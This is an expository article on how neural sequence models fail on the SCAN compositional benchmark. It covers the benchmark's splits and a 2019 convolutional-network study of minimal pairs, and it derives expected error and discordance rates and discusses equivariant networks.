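# Minimal pairs and unsystematic errors: how neural sequence models fail on compositional tasks

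## Compositional rules, the SCAN task and minimal pairs

A task is compositional when the right answer to a complex input follows from the answers to its parts and the way the parts combine. Examples include working out 3 × (2 + 5) and understanding most sentences. Neural sequence models, which turn one string of symbols into another, often do well on compositional tasks, but not perfectly. A minimal-pair test can check whether a network that gets 70 per cent of the answers right has learned some of the rules and missed the rest. The researcher takes an input that the network handles correctly, swaps one word for another of exactly the same kind, and checks whether the answer is still right. A network that followed the rules would handle both inputs equally well. Networks sometimes get one right and the other wrong, and researchers disagree about what to conclude from this.

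### Rules and systematicity

A compositional rule determines the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts. For example, "X twice" means do X, then do X again, whatever X is. The general principle that an expression's meaning depends on its parts and their arrangement is a weak constraint. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that even a dictionary listing every whole sentence with its meaning satisfies this principle, because each sentence then counts as a single part. The important question in practice is whether a learner uses the same parts and rules that generated the data.

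The usual evidence that people do use such rules is systematicity. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They contrasted this with memorising a phrase book, where a tourist can learn one sentence without learning any other because the entries are independent. They explained the difference by arguing that sentences have constituents, so a speaker who can put "John" and "the girl" into the two slots around "loves" can also swap them. Thought has the same pattern, they argued, so mental representations must have constituents too. Connectionist models (networks of simple units whose connection strengths change with training) can represent a sentence without constituents, so a network that represents "John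 loves the girl" may be unable to represent "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could at best implement a symbol system.

They limited the claim to syntax. Vocabulary does work like a phrase book, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "conifer".

A symbol system can also have gaps if its designer restricts which names may fill which slot. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) grant this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, but reply that somebody has to add and justify that restriction, whereas a symbol system is systematic by default. They also note that Paul Smolensky, one of the chief opponents in the original debate, accepted this part of the argument. Smolensky denied only that networks were a dead end, and proposed a special class of them that binds each word to its role mathematically.

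Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 question was about how to explain systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. For example, a language with two names and one relation has exactly four sentences. A list of those sentences reproduces its speakers' behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain why every speaker knows all four rather than only three. Experiments on trained networks measure behaviour, and there "systematicity" means, more narrowly, applying a rule in the same way to every item of the right type. Even if a network passed every behavioural test, that would not answer the 1988 question.

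### The SCAN language

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a small artificial language for measuring systematicity in this narrower sense. Each input is a command in simplified English with exactly one correct output, a sequence of actions. Researchers still use SCAN. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) includes it among four standard benchmarks, and *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) uses one of its divisions as a control.

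SCAN has 13 words: the verbs "walk", "look", "run", "jump" and "turn", the directions "left" and "right", the modifiers "opposite", "around", "twice" and "thrice", and the conjunctions "and" and "after". Its six actions are WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). In the table below, u stands for any of the first four verbs and x or y for a longer phrase. The rules for "right" are the same with RTURN in place of LTURN.

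| Phrase | Action sequence |
|---|---|
| u left | LTURN, then u |
| u opposite left | LTURN LTURN, then u |
| u around left | LTURN, then u, four times over |
| x twice | x x |
| x thrice | x x x |
| x and y | x, then y |
| x after y | y, then x |

Unlike the other verbs, "turn" has no action of its own and never occurs without a direction. So "turn left" is just LTURN, "turn opposite left" is two left turns, and "turn around left" is four.

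The command "look opposite right thrice" works out as follows.

1. "Look" gives LOOK.
2. "Opposite right" puts two right turns in front of it: RTURN RTURN LOOK.
3. "Thrice" repeats the whole of that: RTURN RTURN LOOK RTURN RTURN LOOK RTURN RTURN LOOK.

A command with a conjunction takes a little more care, because "after" reverses the order. Here is "jump opposite left after walk around left".

1. The part following "after" comes first. "Walk around left" gives LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
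2. The part before "after" is "jump opposite left", which gives LTURN LTURN JUMP.
3. Joined in that order, they make LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP, eleven actions in all.

"Twice" and "thrice" apply only to the verb phrase directly before them, so "walk and jump twice" means one walk and two jumps. A command can contain at most one conjunction, so the longest commands have nine words and the longest action sequences have 48 steps.

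These limits make the language finite, and its size is easy to work out. There are 34 verb phrases. Four are plain verbs ("turn" cannot stand alone). Ten consist of a verb and a direction, since all five verbs combine with both directions, and another ten have "opposite" and ten more "around". Each of the 34 can occur plain, with "twice" or with "thrice", which makes 34 × 3 = 102 phrases. A command is either one of these 102 or two of them joined by "and" or "after":

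102 + 2 × 102² = 102 + 20,808 = 20,910.

All but 102 of the commands, then, are conjunctions, and a network has to translate both halves correctly to get one right.

### Splits and scoring

A split divides the commands into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set of new commands. The choice of split determines what kind of generalization the test requires. Five splits are relevant here, and their sizes come from the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

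| Split | Test commands | Training size | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth of all commands | 16,728 | 4,182 |
| Jump | all that contain "jump", except "jump" alone | 14,670 | 7,706 |
| Turn-left | all that contain "turn left", except "turn left" alone | 21,890 | 1,208 |
| Around-right | all in which "around right" follows one of the four action verbs | 15,225 | 4,476 |
| Length | all that need 24 to 48 actions | 16,990 | 3,920 |

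In the random split, no test command appears in training, but the two sets don't differ systematically, and most parts of the test commands will have appeared in training many times in other combinations. The length split trains on commands that need up to 22 actions and tests on those that need 24 or more (no command needs exactly 23).

The jump split comes closest to the 1988 argument. In training, "jump" appears only as a one-word command, alongside every command that the other verbs can form. At test time, the network has to translate "jump twice", "jump around left and run" and thousands of other commands containing "jump". Lake and Baroni repeated the lone command so that it made up about a tenth of the training set. The training size in the table therefore includes 1,467 copies of "jump" along with the 13,203 SCAN commands that do not contain the word. Recurrent networks failed this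 split almost completely. The turn-left split has the same design but was far easier, apparently because the action LTURN appears throughout the training data, in the translations of commands such as "walk left", while JUMP appears only as the translation of "jump".

*Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) questioned whether the jump split is a fair test of composition, although Baroni and Lake had designed it themselves. A network that has met "jump" only in isolation has little reason to group it with "walk" and "run", so its failure may be a failure to learn a new word quickly. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed a similar exemption for vocabulary. Loula and colleagues introduced the around-right split to address this problem. Every word in it is familiar from training, in commands such as "jump around left", "walk right" and "look opposite right", but the combination "around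 right" never appears there. The network has to build it from the two words and from the way "left" and "right" mirror each other everywhere else. Loula and colleagues removed all commands with "turn around right" from the training and test sets, because "turn" follows a different pattern and its presence lowered accuracy, so this split has 19,701 commands in total.

Outputs are scored by exact match, so every action must be correct and in the right place, with none missing or added. For "walk around right", a network that produces seven of the eight actions and then stops scores zero, the same as one that produces nonsense. Long outputs are the most likely to fail. If a network got each action right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about 79 per cent of 24-step sequences but only 62 per cent of 48-step ones.

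### The networks

Most of the networks in this literature are encoder-decoders. The encoder turns the words of the command into vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder uses these to produce the output one action at a time, with each action depending on the ones before it. The rules are not programmed in; training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the correct sequences. The three main types differ in how they combine information from different words.

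A recurrent network reads the command in order and updates a running summary at each word: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, wₜ), where wₜ is the vector for the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, and f is a function that the network learns. LSTMs and GRUs are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the previous summary each update keeps. In the simplest design, the decoder receives only the final summary. Many versions add attention, which gives the decoder a weighted average of the summaries at all positions, with new weights for each action it produces.

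A convolutional network computes the vector for each position from a window of a few neighbouring words, rather than from a running summary. It stacks several layers so that information from further away can reach each position. A transformer relies on attention throughout instead of a window, so any word can directly affect any other, however far apart they are. Neither design reads the words one after another, so both need an added signal that marks each word's position. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the convolutional design may favour compositional solutions because it merges small local pieces into larger ones layer by layer, though the same local bias could make it harder to relate distant words.

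### Two kinds of minimal pair

The phrase "minimal pair" comes from linguistics, where it first meant two words that differ in a single sound, such as "let" and "lit". Researchers who study language models usually use it for two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one acceptable and the other not. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" form such a pair in *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. A model scores a point when it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) report that similar benchmarks now cover more than a hundred languages, and they consider the labels the weak point of the method. Speakers do not always agree with the designers' labels. For 19 of the 348 BLiMP pairs that human judges rated,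 at most half of the judges picked the sentence labeled acceptable.

Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, used the term "minimal pair" for two SCAN commands that differ in one verb, such as "run twice and look" and "walk twice and look". Unlike the sentences in a grammatical minimal pair, both commands are well formed. The network translates each one separately, and each translation is right or wrong by itself, so there is no preference to measure. The labels are not in dispute either, because the SCAN grammar determines both answers. A grammatical pair tests whether a model distinguishes two sentences that it should treat differently. The same rules apply to both SCAN commands, so a network that uses those rules should succeed on both or fail on both. The correct outputs still differ, since one contains RUN where the other contains WALK. In the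 synonym test of Hupkes and colleagues, by contrast, the swapped words have the same meaning and the output should not change.

The two words should be equally difficult if they are distributionally equivalent, meaning they occur in exactly the same contexts in the data. In SCAN as a whole, "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" are equivalent. Exchanging "walk" and "run" in all 20,910 commands gives the same set of commands, so nothing in the data could make one verb harder than the other.

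However, a network learns only from the training set, and a split can remove the equivalence between words there. In the jump split, "walk", "look" and "run" remain equivalent to each other but not to "jump", so a fair minimal pair leaves "jump" in place and swaps one of the other three verbs for another. In the around-right split, all four verbs remain equivalent, but "left" and "right" do not. The random split preserves the equivalence only approximately, because "run twice and look" may end up in the training set and "walk twice and look" in the test set.

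## The 2019 experiment in which errors cut across the rules

Dessì and Baroni set out to compare convolutional and recurrent networks on SCAN, not to study minimal pairs. Recurrent networks had failed the jump and around-right splits almost completely. The earlier SCAN papers had left convolutional networks for future work, and these had meanwhile caught up with recurrent networks in machine translation. Dessì and Baroni presented their results in a five-page paper at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Florence in July 2019. The convolutional network did far better than the recurrent ones but still got about a third of the jump commands wrong, so they examined its errors to find out why.

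### The network and the search

The experiment used the encoder-decoder from *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) unchanged. Each layer works on a window of k neighbouring positions, where k is the kernel width. Half of the numbers a layer computes become gates, which multiply the other half by factors between 0 and 1. Each extra layer adds k − 1 positions to the span of input that can affect an output, so six layers of width 5 cover 1 + 6 × 4 = 25 positions, while the longest SCAN command has nine words. The decoder processes the actions it has already produced in the same way, but its windows extend only backwards. Each decoder layer also has its own attention over the command, so a six-layer decoder attends to the command six times for every action.

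Training used 100,000 commands drawn at random, with replacement, from the training set. In the jump split, each command came up about seven times on average.

Researchers normally choose a network's settings by holding back part of the training data and keeping the settings that do best on it. Dessì and Baroni considered this unsuitable for SCAN because the held-back commands would resemble the training set and not the test set. They instead tried every combination of six batch sizes, three learning rates, three layer sizes, five depths (6 to 10 layers), three kernel widths (3, 4 and 5) and three amounts of dropout (randomly switching off units during training). This gives 2,430 configurations, which they report as "about 2.5K". They trained each one five times with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random starting weights and the order of its data.

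The reported accuracies for each split come from the configuration with the best average on that split's test set. They are somewhat optimistic because the highest of 2,430 averages is partly due to luck. The recurrent baselines had the same advantage to a lesser degree, since Lake and Baroni searched 180 architectures.

### Accuracy

The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets where the original papers report one.

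| Network | Random | Jump | Around-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 (2.7) |
| GRU with attention | 100.0 (0.0) | 12.5 (6.6) | not tested |
| Convolutional | 100.0 (0.0) | 69.2 (8.2) | 56.7 (10.2) |

The LSTM results come from Lake and Baroni, except those for around-right, which come from Loula and colleagues. The GRU results come from *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) and are averages over three runs. Without attention, the GRU got none of the jump commands right.

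The convolutional network scored far above chance on both splits. A correct guess would have to match an entire action sequence, and Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, puts chance level on these splits at practically zero. On the jump split, the network translated roughly 5,300 of the 7,706 test commands correctly and failed on about 2,400. On the around-right split, it got about 2,500 right and 1,900 wrong.

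Dessì and Baroni reported results for two other splits in a footnote. Accuracy was nearly perfect on turn-left, where recurrent networks already did well. It was near zero on the length split, because this architecture learns a separate vector for each position and the longer outputs needed positions that never occurred in training.

### The missing-rule hypothesis

A network should score 100 per cent on the jump split if it has learned all the rules, and close to zero if it has learned none. The obvious explanation for a score of 69 per cent, the missing-rule hypothesis, is that the network had learned only some of them. Dessì and Baroni gave the example of a network that learns a rule for "X twice" but not the one for "X thrice", so that it translates "jump twice" correctly and fails on "jump thrice".

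SCAN makes the hypothesis easy to check, because each rule belongs to a single word. If a rule is missing, errors should be concentrated in commands that contain its word. In the paper's own example, the word is "thrice", which appears in 4,277 of the 7,706 test commands in the jump split. A network that failed all of them could score at most 44.5 per cent, so the actual score of 69.2 per cent shows that the rule was not completely absent. A rule that works half of the time fits the total much better. If half of the "thrice" commands failed and everything else succeeded, accuracy would be 72 per cent. Error rates would then differ clearly, at 50 per cent among commands with "thrice", 28 per cent among those with "walk" and 20 per cent among those with "twice".

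For every command word, Dessì and Baroni computed the proportion of test commands containing it that the model got wrong. These error rates were "relatively stable across command words", with no peak that would tie the errors to a particular rule. They also read through the errors and saw no system in them.

Errors on SCAN do not always follow this pattern. Lake and Baroni had examined one LSTM on the turn-left split, a typical run with 45 errors. All 45 were conjunctions in which one half was plain "turn left" (22 cases) or "turn left thrice" (23 cases). The network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". The errors clustered tightly around two particular phrases, but oddly, they corresponded to no rule of the language.

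It also exposes a weakness of counting errors by single words. Every test command in the turn-left split contains both "turn" and "left", so the error rates for these two words equal the overall average whatever the network does, and a word-by-word chart would have shown the cluster faintly at best. The same is true of "jump" in the jump split and of "around" and "right" in the around-right split. Dessì and Baroni did not test combinations of words. If their network had trouble mainly with "around" and "thrice" in the same phrase, the failures would raise the rates for both words a little and might not stand out. Each failed command also counts as an error for all of its words, including those in a half that the network translated correctly, which further reduces the differences between words.

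The chart shows the errors of the "best CNNs", in the plural, but the paper does not state whether the rates pool several seeds. If they do, five networks that each missed a different rule could average out to similar error rates across the rules.

### Two minimal pairs

The minimal pairs are harder to explain away, because they compare two commands that differ in a single verb. Dessì and Baroni published two.

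| Split | Correct | Failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | jump left after walk | jump left after run | The output lacked the jump |
| Around-right | run around right | walk around right | The output ended too early |

In the first pair, the correct outputs are WALK LTURN JUMP and RUN LTURN JUMP. Both commands contain the new element, "jump left", and differ only in the familiar verb beside it. Yet the error occurred in the output for "jump left": the network produced the jump when the command contained "walk" and omitted it when the command contained "run".

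The second pair has no conjunction. "Run around right" means turning right and then running, four times, and the network produced all eight actions correctly. For "walk around right", it stopped before the end. Both commands again involve the same difficult step, combining "around" with "right" for the first time.

"Walk" and "run" are distributionally equivalent in both training sets, so a network could pick up only accidental differences between them, such as how often the random draw included a particular command or what initial values the two words' vectors had.

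Loula and colleagues had seen something similar in an LSTM. It translated "jump right after walk around right" correctly but failed on "walk around right" by itself, producing a left turn in place of one of the four right turns.

Dessì and Baroni write that they "often" found discordant pairs, in which the network gets one member right and the other wrong, but they do not report how many. Such pairs could make up a tenth of all pairs or nearly half, and the two published examples are consistent with either figure. They also do not report whether the same command failed under all five seeds, which would help to distinguish a stable weakness from an accident of one training run.

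Dessì and Baroni concluded from the flat error rates and the minimal pairs that the network had generalized a good deal without learning systematic rules. They suggested that the distinction between statistical pattern matching and symbolic composition may be less sharp than participants in the debate had assumed.

### Instability across seeds

The standard deviations of 8.2 and 10.2 points are large for networks that differ only in their seed. Among the ten best configurations for the jump split, average accuracy varied little, but the five runs within a configuration differed widely. On around-right, accuracy varied with both the seed and the settings. Even the low end of this range was well above the best recurrent results.

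One configuration did reasonably well on every split: six layers of 512 dimensions, kernels of width 5, a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 25 tokens and a dropout of 0.25. It averaged 99.92 per cent on the random split, 60.67 on jump and 53.25 on around-right. These averages are probably better estimates of what the architecture can do than the top scores, since Dessì and Baroni did not pick this configuration for any one split.

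Popa, Havard and colleagues (2021), a French group, repeated the jump experiment with the same architecture in *Contribution d’informations syntaxiques aux capacités de généralisation compositionelle des modèles seq2seq convolutifs*. They trained 1,620 configurations with three seeds each. The best configuration averaged 68.39 per cent, close to the 2019 figure, and the best single network reached 84.88. They then added brackets to the commands to show the grammatical structure. Full bracketing raised the best average to 80.62 per cent. Without the innermost brackets, which enclose single verbs such as "jump" and so mark them as words of one kind, the best average was only 65.06. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in treating "jump" as a verb like the others. They did not report errors by word, so their replication supports the 2019 score but does not test the flat error profile.

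Like convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs can be unstable. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) found that both had high variance across five seeds on SCAN, and that the variance shrank as the training data included more verbs.

### Kernel width and attention

Dessì and Baroni also tried to find out which parts of the network produced the improvement. They first guessed that it was the wide kernels, which force the network to process several neighbouring items together and so might encourage it to learn templates such as "X around right". To test this, they took the configuration that did well everywhere and varied the kernel widths of its encoder and decoder separately from 1 to 5.

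Wider windows helped in both the encoder and the decoder on the random split, which confirmed the guess. The trend was less consistent on the jump split, though the widest combination was best and the narrowest worst. On around-right, the widest encoder was again best, but the best decoder was the narrowest, with width 1. With that decoder, accuracy on around-right rose above the best result on the jump split. The 56.7 per cent in the main table comes from a search over widths 3 to 5, so it understates what this type of network can do on around-right.

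This result surprised Dessì and Baroni, who wrote that they had no explanation for it. Every test command in the around-right split needs at least eight actions, and keeping count should be easier when the decoder has access to more of its own output. At width 1, the convolutions receive only the most recent action and its position, and all other information has to come from attention to the command.

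Bastings and colleagues had suggested an explanation that may apply. SCAN outputs can be produced almost phrase by phrase from the command, with little need to remember earlier actions, so a powerful decoder may mostly pick up accidental regularities in the training outputs. When they removed the connection that feeds the previous action back into their GRU, its accuracy rose from 59.1 to 90.8 per cent on turn-left but fell from 12.5 to 0.7 per cent on jump. Dessì and Baroni's narrow decoders also helped on one split and hurt on jump, though the two changes to the decoder differ and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

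The width of the decoder also affected the kind of error. Narrow decoders tended to skip a chunk of the sequence, for example by turning and jumping three times instead of four for "jump around right". Wide decoders were more likely to get the length right but substitute an action, such as a left turn for a right turn. Dessì and Baroni called this observation impressionistic, but they supported it by measuring the lengths of the wrong outputs, which on both splits varied considerably more around the correct length when the decoder was narrow. The failures in both published minimal pairs are omissions.

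They also examined attention, removing it from some of the six decoder layers and keeping it only in, for example, the first layer, the first two or the last two. Accuracy on the random split hardly changed. On the jump and around-right splits, it dropped sharply in most cases, although on each split one reduced version did as well as the full network. Repeating attention across layers thus seems useful but not strictly necessary.

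The experiment did not isolate what made the convolutional network better than the recurrent ones. The best LSTM had about a quarter as many parameters as the convolutional network, and shallow convolutional networks could not handle even the random split in informal trials. Dessì and Baroni left a matched comparison to later work.

### The same splits with transformers

They also left out transformers, which they considered more cumbersome to train. Dessì returned to transformers two years later. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) found that a standard transformer scored 3.4 per cent on jump and 97.6 per cent on around-right, whereas the convolutional network had done worse on around-right than on jump. The two splits evidently require different abilities, so architectures cannot be ranked on a single scale of "compositional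 ability".

Chaabouni and colleagues then borrowed features from the convolutional design. Gating the transformer's attention and adding a learned preference for certain distances between words raised its jump accuracy to 43.0 per cent. When they kept the gate but replaced the attention among the words with convolutions, accuracy was only 25.7 per cent on jump and 38.4 per cent on around-right, so convolution alone does not seem to explain the 2019 result. Plain transformers still fail the jump split. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), two-layer transformers got no test command right under any of the training schedules tried. Specialised systems do solve SCAN. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59 per cent for one trained on randomly generated grammars.

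The transformer's errors on the jump split also look more uniform than those of the convolutional network, which could produce JUMP after "walk" and omit it after "run". Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022), in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, examined a transformer with 3.5 per cent accuracy. In 79.8 per cent of test cases it left out JUMP and repeated an output from the training set, for example by translating "jump left twice" as if it were "walk left twice". In more than 63 per cent it got the structure wrong, for instance by ignoring a final "thrice". When they added 15 invented verbs to the training data, accuracy rose to 63.65 per cent.

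## How a minimal-pair test of rule learning is designed and read

Testing the missing-rule hypothesis requires measuring the error rate for each command word and the share of minimal pairs that are discordant. Dessì and Baroni reported on both but did not work out what values to expect if the hypothesis were true or false. These values are easy to derive because SCAN has few enough commands to count exactly. The predicted figures that follow are original calculations from the SCAN grammar, not published results.

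### Predicted error profiles

Suppose a network translates every test command in the jump split correctly except those that contain "thrice". SCAN has 102 phrases that can stand alone or on either side of a conjunction, and 68 of them lack "thrice". Of those 68, 14 contain "jump" and 54 do not. The number of test commands without "thrice" is therefore

14 + 2 × (68² − 54²) − 1 = 3,429.

The factor of 2 accounts for the two conjunctions, and the final 1 is subtracted because the bare command "jump" is in the training set. The network fails the other 4,277 and scores 3,429 / 7,706 = 44.5 per cent.

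Other words also have high error rates, because a conjunction fails if either half does. "Walk" appears in 1,764 test commands, and 980 of these contain "thrice", so its error rate is 55.6 per cent. "Twice" appears in 4,277 commands, and 1,708 of these have "thrice" in the other half, so its error rate is 39.9 per cent. The rate for "twice" is lower only because a phrase that ends in "twice" cannot also end in "thrice".

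The table compares this profile with three others, in per cent. In the second column, "thrice" fails at random half of the time and everything else works. In the third, every command has a 30.8 per cent chance of failing, which matches the overall error rate of the 2019 network. The last column describes a network that applies every rule correctly but has a 2.63 per cent chance of getting each action wrong, so its overall error rate is also 30.8 per cent.

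| Commands containing | "Thrice" missing | "Thrice" fails half the time | Equal chance of error | Slips on single actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thrice | 100 | 50 | 30.8 | 35.7 |
| twice | 39.9 | 20.0 | 30.8 | 31.0 |
| around | 55.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 41.7 |
| walk (or look, or run) | 55.6 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 31.8 |
| turn | 55.6 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 26.8 |

A missing rule produces an obvious peak in the error rate. Slips produce smaller differences, which arise because longer outputs leave more room for slips, and "around" and "thrice" lengthen outputs while "turn" shortens them. Rates between 27 and 42 per cent might still be described as "relatively stable" on a bar chart, so the 2019 description is consistent with both slips and a uniform chance of error.

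The overall score and its spread also exclude the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which one word's rule is entirely absent. The same kind of count gives the best possible score for a network that lacks the rule for any one of SCAN's eight modifiers, directions and conjunctions. The highest of these scores is 50.4 per cent, for a network without "around" or without "opposite", and the observed average was 69.2. That average could still arise if some seeds learned everything and others lacked a rule, but the standard deviation would then be well above 20 points, and it was 8.2. Versions of the hypothesis in which a rule works only part of the time, or only in some contexts, remain possible.

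### Swap invariance and discordant pairs

To state exactly what it means to treat "walk" and "run" alike, let σ be the exchange of the two verbs. Applied to a command, σ turns every "walk" into "run" and every "run" into "walk". Applied to an output, it does the same with WALK and RUN. A network f is swap-invariant if, for every command x,

f(σ(x)) = σ(f(x)).

Swapping the verbs in the input swaps the corresponding actions in the output and changes nothing else. Mathematicians call this property equivariance, and use "invariance" for outputs that do not change.

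The correct translation of SCAN has this property. Akyürek and Andreas (2022) prove in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* that many other tasks have it too. If an example's validity depends only on the types of its words and on which symbols match in meaning, swapping two words of the same type, along with their meanings, turns every valid example into another valid one.

They stress that the exchange must go both ways. In one of their examples, a question asks how many yellow objects a picture contains. Swapping yellow and green in both the question and the picture leaves the answer correct. Changing yellow to green everywhere, but not green to yellow, can leave the picture with two green objects when the recorded answer is one.

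A swap-invariant network produces no discordant pairs. If it gets x right, then f(σ(x)) = σ(f(x)) = σ(c(x)) = c(σ(x)), where c(x) is the correct output for x, so it also gets σ(x) right. The same argument starting from σ(x) shows that if it fails one member, it fails both. A network that lacks only the rule for "thrice" is swap-invariant. Either both members of a walk–run pair contain "thrice" or neither does, so the predicted number of discordant pairs is zero.

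In the jump split, replacing "walk" with "run" has the same effect as exchanging the two verbs. Every test command contains "jump" and at most one other verb, so "walk" and "run" never occur together, and the 1,764 test commands with "walk" match the 1,764 with "run" one to one. In the around-right split, a command can contain both verbs. Exchanging them in "walk around right and run" gives "run around right and walk", but replacing only "walk" gives "run around right and run", which is a different kind of command because it repeats a verb.

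Now suppose that errors strike each command independently with probability e. Either member can be the one that fails, so the expected share of discordant pairs is

e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

For e = 0.308 this is 43 per cent, or about 750 of the 1,764 pairs.

Most realistic cases lie between zero and 43 per cent, because some commands are harder than others whichever verb they contain. If both members of pair i fail independently with the same probability eᵢ, and ē is the average of these probabilities, the expected share of discordant pairs is

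2ē(1 − ē) − 2Var(eᵢ).

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between pairs. It is zero when all pairs are equally hard, and the formula then gives the independent rate. When every eᵢ is either 0 or 1, as with a missing rule, the two terms cancel and the formula gives zero. If the "thrice" rule failed at random half the time, 28 per cent of the walk–run pairs would be discordant, whereas slips on single actions would make 39 per cent discordant.

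A high discordance rate is therefore strong evidence against a missing rule but weak evidence about what the network has learned instead. The slipping network applies every rule and still has almost as many discordant pairs as a network whose errors are entirely random. The four-point gap between them is too small to support a conclusion, because both figures depend on idealised assumptions.

Counting right and wrong answers also misses cases where a network gets both commands wrong in different ways. Suppose it translates "jump left after walk" as WALK LTURN and "jump left after run" as RUN JUMP. The pair is not discordant, because both outputs are wrong. But the network is not swap-invariant, because exchanging WALK and RUN in the first output gives RUN LTURN, not RUN JUMP. Comparing the outputs after this exchange detects such cases.

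### Networks with the invariance built in

Gordon, Lopez-Paz, Baroni and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, proposed that compositionality in language is a form of equivariance, and built networks that are equivariant by design. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, explain and extend the method.

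An ordinary network stores one vector for each word, but the equivariant network stores a small table for each verb, with one row for every permutation in a chosen set. White and Cotterell use four permutations for the verbs, which move each verb zero, one, two or three places along the cycle "walk", "look", "run", "jump". Moving a verb along the cycle only reorders the rows of its table. The later layers treat all rows alike, so they preserve the reordering, and the final layer converts it into the matching change of action. A network that has learned to translate "walk twice" must therefore also translate "jump twice" correctly, even though that command never occurs in training.

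This removes most of the errors on the splits that require a familiar rule to work with a new word. White and Cotterell report that the network of Gordon and colleagues scores 99.1 per cent on jump and 92.0 on around-right, while White and Cotterell's own network scores 100 on both. For around-right, they use two permutations, one that swaps "left" and "right" and one that leaves them unchanged. The researchers have to tell the network in advance which words are equivalent and which actions belong to them. White and Cotterell regard this as the main limitation, because nobody has such a list for ordinary text.

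The built-in guarantee is also narrow, because all verbs in a command move along the cycle together. The four permutations either leave "walk after run" unchanged or turn it into "look after jump", "run after walk" or "jump after look". The guarantee therefore links each of the sixteen commands of this form to only three others. It does not cover the discordant pair from 2019, "jump left after walk" and "jump left after run", because no step along the cycle changes "walk" to "run" while leaving "jump" in place. A set of all 24 permutations of the four verbs would cover it, but White and Cotterell chose the smaller set to save computation.

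In practice, their network learned the missing part during training. They took commands with two verbs and tracked the probability that the network assigned to the correct output for all 16 versions. In the example they plot, the versions at first formed four groups of four, with equal probabilities within each group, as the theory requires. With more training, all 16 probabilities became equal because of the network's design. One component matches each action to an input word using only the words' categories (such as "verb"), and another translates the matched word. Once the matching is nearly certain, each action depends on only one word, so changing one verb doesn't affect the translation of the other.

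Equivariant networks also show that a network can be swap-invariant without having learned the rules. On the length split, White and Cotterell's network scores only 28.5 per cent, and Gordon and colleagues' network scores 15.9 per cent. A swap-invariant network can fail most of a test set, provided it fails equivalent commands together. A low discordance rate is therefore a sign of correct rules only when accuracy is also high.

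### Where the difference between "walk" and "run" comes from

An ordinary network isn't built to treat "walk" and "run" alike, but the two words are distributionally equivalent in the jump training set. If the network gets one command in a walk–run pair right and the other wrong, the difference must therefore come from chance, in the starting weights or in the choice and order of training examples. A symmetry argument makes this precise and also gives a prediction about results across many seeds.

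1. Take any set of starting weights and exchange the numbers attached to "walk" with those attached to "run", and likewise for the two actions. Since all these numbers come from the same distribution, the new starting weights are exactly as probable as the old ones.
2. Take the sequence of training examples and exchange the verbs in each. The new sequence is also as probable as the old one.
3. Train from the new weights on the new sequence. Every update mirrors the corresponding update in the original run, so the result is the original network with "walk" and "run" exchanged.
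4. For every run that succeeds on the "walk" command and fails on the "run" command, there is thus an equally probable run with the opposite result.

Over many seeds, then, both members of the pair should fail equally often.

Several papers prove general versions of this reasoning. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) shows that gradient descent treats permuted inputs alike in fully connected networks whose starting weights are independent draws from one distribution. With symmetric starting weights, the same holds for common variants such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) study networks that differ only in their starting weights and are trained on symmetric data. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the average prediction of many such networks is exactly equivariant, although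 the individual networks are not. The result holds throughout training and for inputs unlike the training data, which matters for SCAN because the jump test commands are unlike the training commands.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the assumption of infinite width and allows training on random batches. It requires that the starting weights have a symmetric distribution and that the architecture has no inherent bias against the symmetry. Its counterexample is an image network whose filters have a lopsided shape, so rotating one produces a filter that the architecture does not allow. Swapping two words causes no such problem in a network that stores a separate vector for each word, because either word can have any vector.

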